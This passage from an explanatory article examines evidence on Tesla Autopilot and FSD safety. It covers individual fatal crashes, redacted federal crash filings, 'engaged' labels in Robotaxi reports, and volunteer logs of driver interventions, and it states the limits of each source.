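It is hard to work out what the software did in an individual crash. One of the most discussed cases of 2026 was a fatal crash in Texas in which a Tesla hit a house. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, found that the driver had overridden FSD, as Campbell reported in July. NHTSA is also investigating the crash.

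The finding makes it much harder to blame the software but doesn't entirely clear it. Drivers can override FSD by mistake, to go faster, or because the car is doing something wrong.

The public gets no such finding for most fatal crashes. Lambert (2026) began matching local news reports with Tesla's federal filings in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. One match was the fatal stop-sign crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey. The local reports didn't mention driver assistance, but Lambert found that Tesla's filing marks the system as "Verified Engaged" and redacts three fields.

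The public record doesn't show whether Autopilot or FSD was on in this case, and the difference matters a great deal. Ordinary Autopilot doesn't stop for stop signs, so a driver using it on that road had to stop the car. FSD is supposed to stop, so if it was on, the software made a dangerous error that the driver also missed.

The record is also partly redacted for a crash in which a Tesla crossed the median of Route 55 in New Jersey and killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). The records of the three crashes that Hill and Parkinson described have similar gaps.

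Tesla claims the redacted details are confidential business information. The senators wrote that Tesla is the only company that routinely redacts them, and that NHTSA's chief counsel can review such claims. It is hard to see what a competitor would learn from knowing whether a car was on Autopilot or FSD, though a company may have a legitimate reason to hide how its software works. The redactions may even hurt Tesla, because they let people blame FSD for crashes that happened on Autopilot.

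The label "engaged" can be misleading even without redactions. Motorhead found five Robotaxi crash reports in which a remote operator was driving, though Tesla had marked the automated system as engaged in all of them.

### Logs of interventions

Some owners record their drives in shared online logs, noting the miles, the software version and each time they had to step in. These logs avoid two of the problems with crash rates. They include errors the driver caught, which are far more common than crashes, and they show the miles driven, which videos and federal reports don't.

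The volunteer log that Electrek compared with AMCI's road test contains only about 80 critical disengagements. If chance were the only source of error, that count would put the average distance between them at roughly 140 to 220 miles. But the volunteers choose their own roads and decide for themselves what is "critical". They know what the log is for, and some may want the next version to do well. A few people who drive a lot can also dominate the average.

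The logs are better for comparing versions than for measuring absolute safety, if mostly the same people drive the same roads. In city driving, the average distance between critical interventions rose from 21 miles on version 12.5 to 40 on the next version. If the volunteers kept their habits, the newer version made about half as many serious errors per mile.

Combining those figures with Tesla's crash rates gives a very rough idea of how drivers' performance changed. One critical intervention every 21 miles is about 48,000 per million miles. Tesla's rate off the highway in 2024 was 0.58 airbag crashes per million miles, so there were around 83,000 critical interventions for every crash. In 2025, with one intervention every 40 miles and 0.34 crashes per million, there were about 74,000 for every crash.

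Taken literally, the calculation implies that drivers became slightly worse at catching errors, but that a large improvement in the software far outweighed their decline. But the volunteers are not typical drivers, the dates and roads match only loosely, and many "critical" interventions were not needed to prevent a crash. An error of just 20% in the logs could erase or double the small decline in drivers' performance. The calculation is mainly useful for showing which two numbers need to come from the same cars.

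Tesla has much better logs than the volunteers. Two screens in its Utah office showed the miles between interventions across the fleet, and a former employee told Reuters that the number went "up and down like the stock market", with no consistent improvement. This is one person's recollection, and it is hard to reconcile with the fall in city crashes from 2024 to 2025. Tesla could clear up the disagreement by publishing the intervention data.
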